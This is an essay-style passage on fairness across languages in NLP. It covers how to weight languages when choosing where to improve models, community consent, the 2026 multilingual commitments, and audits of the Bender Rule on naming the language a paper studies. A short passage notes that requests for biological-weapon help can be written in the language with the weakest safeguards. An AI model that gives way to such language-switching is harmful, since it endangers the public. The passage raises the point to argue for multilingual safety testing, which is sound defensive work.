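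## Deciding what is owed to speakers of other languages

Measuring a gap between English and Yoruba does not show that anyone has a duty to close it. A developer who can add only three languages must leave out thousands, and every way of choosing the three favours some speakers over others. The developer could serve the most people first, give every language equal weight, or start with the people whom current models serve worst. Some people would instead accept English as a shared language, and others would leave the decision to each language's speakers.

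### Counting people or counting languages

Treating everyone as equals means serving the most people first. Suppose a month of work can improve a model either in Bengali or in a language with 20,000 speakers. The Bengali improvement would reach about 285 million people, according to Roy and Roy's *Structural Silence* (2026). Anyone who chose the smaller language would have to explain to Bengali speakers why each of them counts for so much less than each speaker of the smaller language.

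Language coverage in NLP has not followed the number of speakers very closely. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) found that the approximate economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of research papers about it better than the number of speakers did. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (Ranathunga and de Silva, 2022) looked at widely spoken languages with support from institutions such as schools, and found that 51% of those left out of two popular multilingual models of the time were African.

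Bengali also has less data relative to English than its number of speakers would suggest. Roy and Roy compare 30 billion tokens of Bengali in one large collection with two trillion tokens of English in another, about 67 times as many. This is only a rough guide because the collections differ in purpose. But by the 2019 estimates in Bender's essay in The Gradient, English has only about four times as many speakers as Bengali, even when its 1.13 billion speakers include people who learned it as a second language.

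If developers always serve the most people, speakers of small languages lose every time. They wait while developers add speech support for large languages, then software tools, then whatever comes next. These speakers did not choose a small language and cannot make it a large one. Defenders of this approach can answer that gains in Spanish shrink as models get better at it, so effort should eventually move to other languages. But companies that compete for Spanish-speaking customers have reason to keep improving their models' Spanish.

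Giving every language equal weight would protect speakers of small languages. Supporters of this view value a language in itself, because it carries knowledge and ties people to a place and a past. They can also point to urgency, since a language that nobody passes on may be lost permanently, while a bad Spanish chatbot can be fixed next year. Governments also helped to make some languages small. Bird (2020) recalls in *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* that Australian policy denigrated Aboriginal languages and that children were punished for speaking them. A rule that gives a language less help because it has few speakers adds to that harm.

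If every language literally had equal weight, a language with 200 speakers would count as much as Bengali, and each of its speakers would count more than a million times as much as a Bengali speaker. The weighting also depends on what counts as a single language. Treating Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic as two languages instead of one doubles their combined weight without changing the service anyone receives. People who value languages for their own sake still need evidence that technology keeps languages alive. Bird finds little sign, after 25 years, that even documenting endangered languages has done much to save them.

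### A measure that includes the moral choice

Blasi and colleagues devised a measure that can express either position or a compromise between them. It starts with the usefulness *u* of a technology in each language, which is its performance divided by the best possible performance. If nobody knows the best possible performance, the highest score in any language takes its place. Each language then gets a weight *w* that depends on its number of speakers *n* and on a power τ between 0 and 1:

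*w* = *n*^τ / (the sum of *n*^τ over all languages).

The overall score is the sum of *w* × *u* over all languages. It would be 1 if the technology worked perfectly in every language and 0 if it worked in none.

Take an invented world with three languages, spoken by 900 million, 90 million and 10 million people, in which a dialogue model has a usefulness of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. At power 1, the weights are the languages' shares of all speakers, and the score is

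0.90 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.865.

At power 0, every language has the same weight, and the score is

(0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.533.

The model is the same in both calculations. A company that reported only the 0.865 would be making a moral choice without saying so.

The power determines how much one speaker counts compared with another. At power 1, all speakers count equally. At power 0, a speaker of the smallest language counts 90 times as much as a speaker of the largest, and at power 0.5 about 9.5 times as much. The choice of power also changes which language a developer should work on next. The table shows how much the overall score would rise if the developer made the model perfect in any one of the three languages.

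| Power | Score now | Gain from the language of 900 million | Gain from the language of 90 million | Gain from the language of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.865 | 0.090 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.774 | 0.070 | 0.089 | 0.067 |
| 0 | 0.533 | 0.033 | 0.133 | 0.300 |

The middle language comes first at any power between about 0.37 and 0.60, because it has a fair number of speakers and plenty of room for improvement. Blasi and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on tasks such as translation and question answering. Powers near 1 favoured populous languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. Intermediate powers favoured languages such as Amharic, Bengali, Yoruba, Kurdish and Oromo, and powers near 0 favoured languages of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri. The performance data are from 2021 and earlier, so the rankings are out of date, but anyone can recalculate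 them with new scores.

The result depends on the quality of the usefulness scores. The question-answering tests covered only 17 languages, so the very low score at power 0 partly reflects missing tests. The measure also assumes that everyone counted as a speaker can use the standard form of the language. In one of the few cases with finer data, usefulness was about 10% lower for speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania than for speakers in Kenya. Blasi and colleagues offer the measure as a shared basis for coordinating work and say that it does not replace close study of each group's needs.

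### Starting with the worst served

Whatever the value of the power, the measure never gives people priority on the grounds that a model serves them badly. If two languages have equal numbers of speakers, a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 in one counts exactly as much as a rise from 0.9 to 1.0 in the other. Many people would say the first rise matters more. A mediocre assistant may let someone who has never had a usable one ask about a child's fever at night, while making a good assistant excellent may only save some editing.

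A developer who shares that view can take the square root of each usefulness score before adding them up. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 then counts about two and a half times as much as a rise from 0.9 to 1.0. The worst-language score is the extreme case, since it rises only when the lowest-scoring language improves.

In that extreme form, the rule sets no limit on spending. A language with almost no written text could take the whole budget for years and still score lowest, while languages that scored slightly higher got nothing. A company could also raise its lowest score by dropping support for that language, so the rule has to cover every language users write in.

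The people a model serves worst may not be those who most need help. If a model writes worse Icelandic than Bengali, ranking by model quality alone would put Iceland first. Yet most Icelanders can switch to English, and nearly all of them are online. In rural Bangladesh, only 36.5% of people use the internet, compared with 71.4% in the cities, according to government figures that Roy and Roy cite. Extra weight for the badly served is easier to defend if it accounts for what else people can turn to, which a test of the model can't measure.

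### English as a shared language

People who speak several languages often use each for different purposes, and many would not choose to use their first language with a computer. Bird observes that many Indigenous communities pass on local knowledge in one language and use another, which he calls a vehicular language, for work, school and health care. Speakers already use the vehicular language for most of what language technology does, so he suggests that developers start by improving their systems on local varieties of national and international languages. An assistant that understands Aboriginal English could help a community more than one that writes clumsy sentences in the community's ancestral language. *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios*, also by Bird (2022), distinguishes standardized, local and contact languages and rejects the idea that they all lie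 on one scale from few resources to many.

This is a strong argument for supporting shared languages, but the shared language is often not English. In northern Nigeria it may be Hausa, and in much of East Africa it is Swahili. By the 2019 estimates, about one person in seven worldwide spoke English, and two-thirds of those speakers had learned it as a second language. People with little schooling are less likely to speak it, though they may have the fewest other sources of advice.

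Relying on English also puts the whole burden of learning on speakers of other languages. Roy and Roy cite an experiment in which 294 university students learned less when the material was in a foreign language without language support. In another study, students who were not strongest in English learned a programming concept better from lessons in English and Tamil than from lessons in English alone. Roy and Roy also say that any general-purpose model will explain things in English, but this is out of date, since current models answer in Bengali. The experiments are therefore evidence against an English-only tutor and against telling students to switch to English, but not against today's assistants.

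English-only training is easiest to justify for a product whose users already do the task in English, such as a tool for editing English contracts, and hardest to justify for a public service that people have to use.

### Speaking through another language's categories

The discussion so far has treated usefulness as something a developer can provide more or less of. Some critics think this misses an important wrong. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs done to people in their capacity as knowers. In one form, a group cannot make its experience understood because other people have shaped the available concepts. Critics of language technology say a system built around one language can do this to speakers of another, even when it officially supports their language.

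Hungarian speakers normally use one word for an older brother, *báty*, and another for a younger one, *öcs*. A translation program that always picks *báty* for "brother" will translate "My brother is three years younger than me" as a statement that the speaker's older brother is three years younger. Swahili has separate words for cooked and uncooked rice (*wali* and *mchele*), and so does Japanese (*gohan* and *kome*). A dictionary that connects the two languages through the English word "rice" loses a distinction that both make. More Swahili text would not fix this, because the dictionary's design has nowhere to record the difference.

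In *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity*, Bella, Helm and colleagues (2024) attribute this bias partly to technology and partly to research methods that disregard what language communities need. Their remedy is to build dictionaries and similar resources together with local communities.

The charge is more convincing against a fixed dictionary than against a current dialogue model, which was trained on text containing both Hungarian words and can usually choose between them from context. The injustice lies in some people having no say in the categories that everyone must use, not in missing words, since every language lacks some that others have. Whether a dialogue model is unjust in this way therefore depends on who wrote its guidelines, chose its labels and designed its tests.

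*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West. A health test translated from English may therefore leave out what Indian patients want to know about it. Instead of translating a test, Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, built one called Samiksha with Indian community health workers, who could tell them which terms people use and how long an answer they prefer. A model could score 0.9 on the translated test and much less on one like Samiksha, and either score could count as the model's usefulness under the measure of Blasi and colleagues.

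### Consent and refusal

Speakers who help to design a system may also decide that they do not want it. The case for letting them decide is most developed for Indigenous languages. In *Primum Non Nocere*, Schwartz (2022) argues that these languages are part of the shared heritage of self-governing peoples, not merely languages with very little data. Outside researchers have a long record of exploiting those peoples. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives communities the right to control the intellectual property in their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge.

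Schwartz proposes four obligations for researchers who want to work with Indigenous data. They should learn the history of colonization and the part research played in it. Their work should produce something the community has asked for. They should build a relationship with the community's governing body before the project starts and report to it regularly, much as they would to a funding agency. Finally, they should look for possible harms well in advance, because "it is better to not engage than to cause harm."

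Bird explains how well-meant work can go wrong. In one case he recounts, a speech scientist asked a linguist for recordings of a language and their translations, but did not want the linguist's transcriptions, dictionary or knowledge of its sounds. The scientist wanted to show that a program could work out the language from scratch, so neither the linguist nor the speakers had any part in the work. Bird had promoted large-scale data collection for years, but changed his mind while living in an Aboriginal community in northern Australia. When he asked two friends there about their hopes for their language, they talked about knowledge and children, and an app that records vocabulary does not necessarily help with either.

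Technology can also be used against the people whose language it covers. The speech recognition that lets a farmer dictate a message would also let the police search thousands of recorded calls. Bender's warning about surveillance matters most for marginalized groups, who are more likely to be harmed, so leaving out their language can protect them.

Governments' interests have influenced which languages researchers study. Held, Harris and colleagues (2023) note in *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP* that research on the languages of the Soviet Union surged between 1960 and 1980, and research on those of the Middle East between 2000 and 2010. The United States was in conflict with each region during its surge, and the number of researchers from those regions did not grow in proportion. This shows that wider coverage is not always a response to speakers' wishes, though it does not show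 that the research served surveillance.

A company that omits a vulnerable language to protect its speakers, without asking them, treats them just as it would if it had forgotten them. The omission may not even protect them, because a government that wants to monitor a minority can pay for its own tools. If there is a right to refuse coverage, it belongs to the speakers. Bird, despite his criticism, thinks it would be counterproductive for technologists to give up on Indigenous languages. Bender takes a similar view in Gulan's interview with her, *‘Artificial Intelligence’ Isn’t a Tool*, where she says that communities need to keep control of data in their language and of the technology built with it. Her example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand.

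Leaving the decision to the community is difficult because somebody has to speak for it. Bird concedes that no community has a single voice, and that outsiders can unwittingly side with one clan or gatekeeper. Bengali speakers live in at least two countries and have no council that could consent on their behalf. A young speaker may badly want a tool that the elders reject.

A community that holds recordings of its stories can reasonably refuse to let a company train on them, and the company should have to comply. That right does not give the community authority to stop an adult member from writing to a chatbot in the same language. Nobody can obtain collective consent for a language as widely spoken as Bengali, so protection has to come from privacy law, licences, and asking permission from the people who supply or appear in the data.

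### What each party owes

Much of the disagreement is easier to handle once it is clear whose duty is being discussed, because the parties differ greatly in what they can change and how much they gain from the current arrangement.

A single researcher does not owe anyone wide coverage. A doctoral student who tunes a model on 5,000 free English examples did not cause the shortage of Wolof data and could not end it. The student does owe readers claims that go no further than the evidence, though whether naming the language is enough for that is a separate question. A researcher who chooses to work on Wolof takes on duties to its speakers, including getting permission for the data, asking what would be useful, and not promising benefits the project cannot deliver. Schwartz adds that senior researchers should teach newcomers about these issues before the newcomers start working with Indigenous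 data.

A laboratory that sells a dialogue model around the world owes much more to speakers of other languages. It earns money from them and can see which languages they write in. It should at least test the model in those languages and warn users where it works badly. This duty arises from offering the product, so it holds whether it is people or languages that matter morally.

Safety testing has to go further still, because weak safeguards in one language endanger people who don't speak it. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can write the request in whichever language has the weakest safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, says that tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks need to work across languages. It reports that safety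 training rarely takes place in languages other than English, and then only in a few well-resourced ones.

Above that minimum, a laboratory has to choose which languages to improve, and reasonable people will choose differently. It can at least publish its rule. If it says that it uses something like a power of 0.5, with extra weight for people who have no good alternative, critics can dispute the exponent and the weighting.

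Conferences influence what researchers find worth doing. Blasi and colleagues found that the number of languages in a paper did not predict how often others cited it, so the extra work of covering several languages brought little or no extra academic reward. Organizers can offset this with prizes, special tracks and fair reviewing. Schwartz also wants the ACL to adopt an ethics policy for research with Indigenous communities. The need for one was easy to overlook between 2013 and 2021, when only 11 of 9,602 abstracts from the ACL's main conferences and journals mentioned an Indigenous language of North America and none mentioned one of South America.

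Adding languages to the programme would not be enough to share influence over the field. Held and colleagues found that institutions in Western Europe and in former British settler colonies, such as the United States and Australia, produced over 60% of NLP papers throughout seven decades. A conference could therefore have far more papers on African languages and still have few African authors. Travel grants and meetings in other regions would do more to broaden authorship than a rule on which languages to study.

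Funders have the most freedom to correct the imbalance, because they can pay for work that has no market, and the most influence over who controls that work. Bird reports that national funding programmes and linguists tend to prefer different language activities from the ones communities want supported. He suggests starting with a small pilot to build relationships, then writing proposals together, and he favours funding that goes directly to the Indigenous organization. A funder can support this by paying for the months before there is any data to show, and by accepting that the community may end the project.

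### Two public commitments

The largest AI companies made two public promises about language coverage in 2026. In February, nine companies and research groups signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at a summit in India. Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists them as Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

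Of the two New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, one concerns evidence about how people use AI, and the other is to strengthen evaluations across languages and cultures. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* adds that signatories will work with governments and local organizations on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the agreements as voluntary, so a company that ignored them would risk its reputation but no legal penalty. The commitment to strengthen evaluations is also easy to meet, since a company could do so by testing 16 languages instead of 14.

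Bhatia and colleagues still consider the agreement a major step because it recognizes that testing in English is not enough. To keep it from becoming a formality, they want independent researchers to run tests, companies to publish their results regularly, and speakers of other languages to help design the evaluations. Five months after the summit, the Frontier Model Forum found that most multilingual safety benchmarks covered 10 to 20 languages. It was too soon to judge the effect of the commitments, but the finding provides a baseline.

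In September, the Gates Foundation and dozens of partners published a more ambitious goal, described in the foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*. Within five years, they want an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages AI models currently under-represent to be able to use AI tools in their own language and voice. The partners include Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon, the OpenAI Foundation, UNICEF, Senegal's telecommunications ministry and Masakhane, a network of African language researchers. Meta, which signed in New Delhi, is not on the list.

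Over the first year, the partners promise to "accelerate" work on open language data, measuring progress, turning the data into working tools, and reaching people safely. The commitment does not assign any of this work to a particular partner. The partners "intend" to build a coalition and will contribute in different ways, so no signatory has promised a sum of money, a number of languages or a level of quality. They will report as they reach milestones, but the commitment does not specify what they will say about milestones they miss. An outsider who wants to hold Google or Anthropic to the goal will have to ask each company what its share is.

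Because the goal counts people, it also gives priority to languages with more speakers, like a power of 1 applied to the under-represented languages. In the classification by Joshi and colleagues, classes 1 and 2 together have more speakers than class 0, the group with almost no data, but only about a ninth as many languages. Partners who want to reach as many people as possible will begin with the larger languages, and could reach much of the 3.4 billion before they came to Warlpiri.

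The September text goes further on consent than the published summaries of the New Delhi commitments. It calls for gathering data with consent, for local ownership, and for respect for data sovereignty, which means a community's authority over its own data. But it also calls for open licences that let every builder use the shared data. A community that releases its recordings under a fully open licence can no longer choose who trains on them. The partners will have to let some communities keep their data out of the open collection, or license it on their own terms, and still include those communities' speakers among the people the partners mean to serve.

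## Naming the language studied in a paper

The Bender Rule requires researchers only to name the language they study, so a researcher who tunes a dialogue model on English alone can follow it by writing "English" in the paper. Researchers who work on other languages nearly always name them, while a large share of those who work only on English do not. Several audits have measured how often authors leave the name out. It is much less clear whether naming the language changes what researchers study.

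### From etiquette list to hashtag

Researchers were making untested claims about other languages before anyone proposed a rule about naming the language studied. In the blog post *multilingual not lingual at all* (2006), an NLP researcher admitted to claiming in one or two papers, without any experiments, that the same system could run on languages other than English, given enough labelled data and a native speaker to sort out the details.

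Bender objected to such claims in a 2009 paper. In an extended version, *On Achieving and Evaluating Language-Independence in NLP*, Bender (2011) turned the objection into a list of dos and don'ts. The first is that authors should state which language they study, "even if it's English". They should also say which languages they intend the system to work for, note which parts of the method depend on a particular language, and test any claim of generality on languages that are not closely related. Bender also distinguished between a method that can be applied to a language and one that works well on it, which authors often confused. Software that runs on Turkish data, for example, may still perform badly on it.

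The advice attracted little notice for years. In November 2018, while writing about language resources, Bender found that even some papers presenting English datasets did not say that the data were English. She posted on Twitter that "Natural Language" is not a synonym for "English". The following spring, Nathan Schneider, Yuval Pinter, Robert Munro and Andrew Caines independently began using the terms "Bender Rule" and "Bender Clauses".

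At first the terms covered several practices. Munro suggested "Bender Clauses" as a name for statements of which languages a paper studied. Pinter used it for questions he was adding to his conference reviews, such as which languages the authors had tested and whether a paper on a single language said so in its title or abstract. Some people also used the terms for a general scepticism towards claims of language independence based on tests in one language. By June 2019, the wording had settled as "always name the language(s) you're working on".

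Bender told this history in her 2019 essay in The Gradient. Several posters at that year's conferences had already cited the rule by name. She suspected that having somebody else's named rule to cite made it easier for their authors to break the custom of treating the word "English" as redundant and a little silly.

### Why one word could matter

If a paper called "Making Dialogue Agents More Polite" reported experiments on English conversations without naming the language, readers would probably assume the result applied to dialogue agents in general. Leaving out the language makes a method seem independent of language. Bender compares this with scientists' habit of avoiding "I" and "we", which makes a procedure seem more objective than it is.

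Other researchers then try to improve the method, keeping whatever raises the score on the same English test. After many rounds, the method suits English very well, though nobody intended this. Bender calls this overfitting. The term normally describes a model that has learned the quirks of its training examples instead of a general pattern, but she applies it to researchers who have learned too much from one set of examples.

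A paper on politeness in English can leave the language unnamed, but a paper that does the same work on Korean has to say "Korean", since no reader would assume it. Reviewers then tend to judge the Korean paper as narrower and less important, which makes English the safer choice for the next researcher. In support of this last point, Barkhordar and colleagues analyzed 15,645 reviews and found that bias was far more common when a paper studied a single language other than English.

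According to *The State of NLP Literature* (2019), English is only the second most common language name in paper titles, although researchers do much more work on it than on any other language. The mistake of treating a familiar language as the natural one is much older than computing. *Do we Name the Languages we Study?* (Ducel, Fort and colleagues, 2022) mentions the Port-Royal grammar, an influential seventeenth-century French work that treated French word order as the natural order for all languages and so had to explain German by relating it back to French.

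Dataset names can mislead non-experts about which language a paper studies. Researchers usually call one famous collection of parsed English sentences "the Penn Treebank", although there is also a Penn Chinese Treebank and a Penn Arabic Treebank. The usual defence of leaving out the language's name is that everybody knows the data are English, which is often true of experts but not necessarily of other readers.

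A more serious weakness of the argument is that naming the language interrupts only part of the cycle. It corrects the reader's first impression, and if English papers name their language too, the Korean paper no longer looks uniquely specific. But a research group can write "English" in every abstract and still keep only the methods that do well in English. Preventing that requires testing methods in other languages.

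### What English can hide in a dialogue system

Bender's essay lists eight properties of English that many other languages do not share. Four of them show how a dialogue system can seem general and still depend on English.

Written English separates words with spaces, while Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not, so many programs for those languages must first split the text into words. Suppose a developer scores a chatbot by comparing its answers with reference answers word by word, using a program that treats anything between two spaces as a word. One wrong word in a ten-word English sentence lowers the score by a tenth. A Japanese sentence counts as a single word, so one wrong character reduces the score to zero.

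English words have few forms. Many older booking systems wrote a sentence with a gap and then pasted in the restaurant's name. Dušek and Jurčíček point out in *Neural Generation for Czech* (2019) that this fails in languages where nouns change their endings. *Machine Translation Pre-training for Data-to-Text Generation* (2020) gives the example of the restaurant name Pivo & Basilico, which has to become "Pivu & Basilicu" in a Czech sentence. A team that tested only in English would not have encountered this problem.

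The same property makes the user easier to understand. A booking system keeps a record of what the user wants, such as a cheap restaurant, and early systems often looked for the exact word. This works well in English, because "cheap" stays the same whatever noun it describes and usually matches the entry in an English database. An Italian may say *economico*, *economica*, *economici* or *economiche*, none of which matches the English entry. *Neural Belief Tracker* (2016) warns that research on English understates this difficulty, and it compares numerical representations of the words instead of looking for exact matches.

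Current dialogue models do not paste names into gaps, so they should avoid the worst of these errors, but the tests used to evaluate them may still make them. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*. They point out that researchers developed common measures such as exact match and word error rate largely for English, and that these can mislead when applied to languages with many word forms. An assistant that correctly wrote "Pivu & Basilicu" would fail an exact-match test if the answer key had "Pivo & Basilico".

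English uses word order to show who did what. "The driver insulted the guest" and "The guest insulted the driver" contain the same words but describe opposite events. Russian marks the difference with word endings and can put either person first. A complaints assistant that relied mainly on word order could therefore misidentify who insulted whom in a Russian complaint. Testing it on more English complaints would not reveal this problem.

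The last property is the amount of English text. Google trained BERT, a widely used model from 2018, on 3.3 billion tokens. If a paper says that its method needs only plain text, readers may think this is easy to supply unless they know that the text was English and ran to billions of words. For speakers of Wolof, that much text is the hardest requirement to meet.

### How often authors leave out the name

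In an early count for her 2011 paper, Bender found that 33 of the 45 EACL 2009 papers that studied only English (73%) never stated this directly. Readers had to infer it from the datasets, the examples, or the fact that authors at American universities had collected their data from undergraduates. The omission seemed more common in papers on extracting meaning, such as summarization, than in papers on grammar. Only one paper that did not identify its languages directly had studied anything other than English. It described one of its two speech collections as Italian and the other only as the product of a French project.

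Ducel and colleagues covered much more of the literature, collecting 7,262 papers from ACL conferences between 1979 and 2020 and 6,669 from the Language Resources and Evaluation Conference (LREC) between 2000 and 2020. One member of the team sorted 970 of these papers by hand into four categories. The table shows the result for the 420 ACL papers among them.

| Category | What the paper does | Share of ACL papers |
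|---|---|---|
| Applied | Names the language it studies | 55% |
| Deducible | Leaves out the name but mentions a dataset that a standard catalogue lists under one language | 10% |
| Non-deducible | Leaves out the name and gives no such clue | 22% |
| Non-applicable | Studies no particular language, as in many theoretical papers | 13% |

The second and third categories together make up the 32% of ACL papers that should have named a language and did not. Since 13% had no language to name, the rate of omission among the rest is

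32 / (100 − 13) ≈ 37%.

When a paper didn't name the language it studied but the team could identify it, the language was always English. The team counted a paper as naming its language even if the only mention came at the end.

LREC papers named the language they studied far more often. Ducel and colleagues report that 90% did so and another 8% should have but didn't. The exact figure is uncertain, because in the counts they used to check their software, only 440 of the 550 LREC papers, or 80%, named their language. Either way, the gap between the conferences is large. LREC is a conference about language resources, such as dictionaries and collections of recordings, which are hard to present without saying which language they are in.

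Three colleagues checked 73 of the papers, including some chosen for their difficulty. Their individual rates of agreement with the first reader ranged from 63% to 83%. Sorting papers this way involves judgement even for people, and it is harder for a program.

To cover the remaining 13,000 papers, the team wrote two classifiers. The first counts a paper as naming its language if it contains any of more than 500 language names, so a paper on English that ends by proposing future work on Arabic would pass. The second is meant to correct this by classifying each sentence that contains a language name. The team trained it on 2,625 such sentences from the hand-sorted ACL papers, and it passes a paper if at least one sentence is classified as being about the language under study.

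The second classifier found 97% of the ACL papers that named their language, but about 14% of the papers it labeled as naming one did not. It recognized only 29% of the papers whose language was deducible. These scores may be too high, because its training sentences came from the papers used to check it. Neither classifier can distinguish a paper that wrongly omits its language from a theoretical paper that has none to name. The 32% figure therefore rests on the 420 papers sorted by hand and does not extend to the thousands of others.

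Yong and colleagues looked at newer work on language model safety, where the omission is especially risky. They gathered nearly 300 publications from ACL conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024 whose abstracts contained the word "safe" or "safety". They read these and discarded the 28% that were unrelated to language model safety, which left somewhat more than 200. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never mentioned English. Every paper on another language, or on several, named the languages it studied.

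A safeguard that works in English may fail in Bengali, so readers need to know which languages the researchers tested it in. If a paper says only that a method makes "language models" refuse dangerous requests, a developer in Dhaka could reasonably believe that it has been shown to work in Bengali. The other papers all name the language they studied, so authors can't claim that they don't know how to report it or don't have room.

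| Papers | No language named | Out of | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| EACL 2009 | 73% | English-only papers | Bender |
| ACL, 1979 to 2020 | 37% | Papers that study any language | Ducel and colleagues |
| LREC, 2000 to 2020 | About 8% | Papers that study any language | Ducel and colleagues |
| Safety papers, 2020 to 2024 | 51% | English-only papers | Yong and colleagues |

The first and last rows both describe English-only papers. The fall from 73% to 51% between them is weak evidence of progress because the two counts cover different subjects, the first includes only 45 papers, and the standards differ. Bender counted papers that did not state the language directly, while Yong and colleagues counted those that never used the word "English". A paper that mentioned English only in the name of a dataset could therefore be included in Bender's count but not in theirs.

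### Letting a program find the language

If software could reliably identify which language a paper studies, researchers could at least track the field's language coverage without authors' help. Gagnier and Kirubakaran (2026), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation of Automated Language of Study Extraction*, built the first benchmark for this task. They randomly sampled 431 papers from a large archive of NLP research and independently listed the languages each one studied, finding 62 in all. They counted a language if a paper's researchers had trained or tested on it, analysed it, or translated into or out of it, but not if the paper only mentioned it in passing.

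The two annotators gave identical lists for 73.2% of the papers and settled the rest by discussion. Their agreement was lower for English (0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement) than for Portuguese (0.91) or Hindi (0.89), and lower still for Korean and Italian.

They then tested four language models and an older classifier on 15% of the papers, or about 65. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did best, listing exactly the right languages for 64.6% of them. With so few papers, the difference from the human rate could be due to chance. GPT-4o mini tended to leave languages out, finding only 46% of those it should have listed. Claude 3.5 Haiku found 78% but tended to list too many, and only 36% of its answers were right. Reading the abstract alone worked about as well as reading the whole paper, which makes large surveys much cheaper.

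English was one of the difficult languages for the models to identify, with a best F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.83 for Chinese and Arabic. Some models omitted English when labeling a study of translation between English and low-resource languages, apparently because the paper was mainly about the low-resource ones. Others listed English for a paper on Arabic dialects and for one on Otomi, an Indigenous language of Mexico, though neither paper contains the word "English".

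These models were small or older, and newer ones do better. Barkhordar and colleagues got their 93% accuracy with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their collection was easier, because always answering "English" would be right for most of its papers. In Gagnier and Kirubakaran's benchmark, fewer than half of the papers study English at all.

Most of Gemini's remaining errors came from papers that left English unstated or were vague about which languages they covered. Better software will not fully solve this, because a program has to guess when a paper leaves out the necessary information. Barkhordar and colleagues sometimes assumed English in such cases. This is a sensible way to count papers, but it builds into the software the same assumption that the Bender Rule is meant to stop authors from making.

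### Whether naming changes anything

The share of ACL papers that named their language rose in 2020, the year after Bender's essay, and this is the most direct evidence that the rule had an effect. For most of the previous four decades, the share had stayed between 50% and 60%, with a slight downward trend from 1986 to 2019. Ducel and colleagues suggest that the essay may have caused the rise but do not claim to have shown it.

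One good year is weak evidence. The figure comes from the automatic classifier, and the hand-sorted papers cannot confirm it because there are only ten for each ACL year. If the true share were 55%, the standard error of a sample of ten would be

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 10) ≈ 0.16,

or 16 percentage points, which could hide a substantial change. Even after the rise, the share was no higher than the 68% the classifier found for 1986.

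The share can also rise without any author changing habits, because multilingual papers nearly always name their languages. Suppose that half of English-only papers name English and all other papers name their languages. If English-only papers fall from 90% to 80% of the programme, the overall share rises from

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 55%

to

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 60%.

A fair test of the rule would therefore look at English-only papers separately, year by year. The safety audit separates them but reports 2020 to 2024 together, so it cannot show a trend. A conference could get stronger evidence by reminding a random half of its authors, when they submit, to name the language they studied, then comparing the two groups' papers. It could also check whether the reminded authors made narrower claims or tested more languages in their next paper, as the rule's supporters hope.

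Without such evidence, a sceptic can reasonably object that naming the language may become a formality. An author can add "we experiment on English" to the limitations on the last page, leave the title and general claims unchanged, and choose English again next time. The audits would count this as a success. According to the classifier, 13% of all ACL papers mention a language only once, so some of the apparent compliance may be of this kind. Meanwhile, authors who work on other languages risk biased reviews when they name them.

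The best defence of the rule that papers should name the language they study is that it makes other improvements easier. A reviewer who sees "English" in the abstract can ask why the title promises more. A developer can see at once that nobody has tested the method in Turkish, and someone auditing language coverage later can count the paper without guessing its language. These benefits hold even if the author names the language only as a formality, but the name is much more useful in the abstract than on the last page.

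Bender called the rule "the bare minimum" in the post that gave it its usual wording, and urged researchers to also publish data statements, which describe the speakers and the language varieties as well. Two other items on her 2011 list do more to keep authors from naming a language without thinking about it, because authors have to consider the question to say which languages a system should work for and which parts of it depend on English.

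Some people want researchers to do more than name the language they study. *Practising responsibility* (2025), a paper about a university course on ethics in NLP, includes a student's complaint that nobody has proposed a concrete solution apart from naming languages and debating the problem in public. The student suggests a quota for papers on English, or a requirement to cover languages with different traits, such as a non-Latin alphabet or flexible word order. The student overlooks the rest of Bender's list, which already recommends testing on dissimilar languages.

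No audit has shown that naming the language changes what people study, but a quota certainly would. It would also push researchers towards languages that nobody on their team can read, and they could easily miss nonsense like Llama 2's answers in Icelandic.

Yong and colleagues propose the much easier step of publishing the languages studied beside each paper accepted at ACL conferences. Authors can already enter these languages in a field on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions to the conferences, but the entries are private.

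A public field would show only what authors chose to enter, and would not show at which stage of training a model was English-only, but it would remove most of the guesswork from the audits. Researchers could search every paper listed as English-only for the word "English" and calculate the rate of omission each year without a classifier to infer the language. They could also track whether authors who name English in their papers go on to study other languages.

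## Writing the language statement for a dataset or model

A language statement is a short text that describes which language varieties the developers of a dataset or model used, whose messages they tested the model on, and who judged its answers. For example, a company in Lagos that wants to reuse a dialogue model needs to know whether the developers used any Nigerian English. A paper that names its language only as English meets the Bender Rule but leaves this out. To write a language statement, authors measure the languages in their data, identify the varieties and the speakers, record who annotated the data, and state what they tested. They then limit the claims in the title, abstract and conclusion to match the statement.

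### The fields of a data statement

Much of this information fits into a data statement, which is a structured description of a dataset. Bender and Friedman (2018) proposed the format in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*. They were concerned about technology that developers build with data from one population and use on another.

| Field | What to record for a dialogue dataset |
|---|---|
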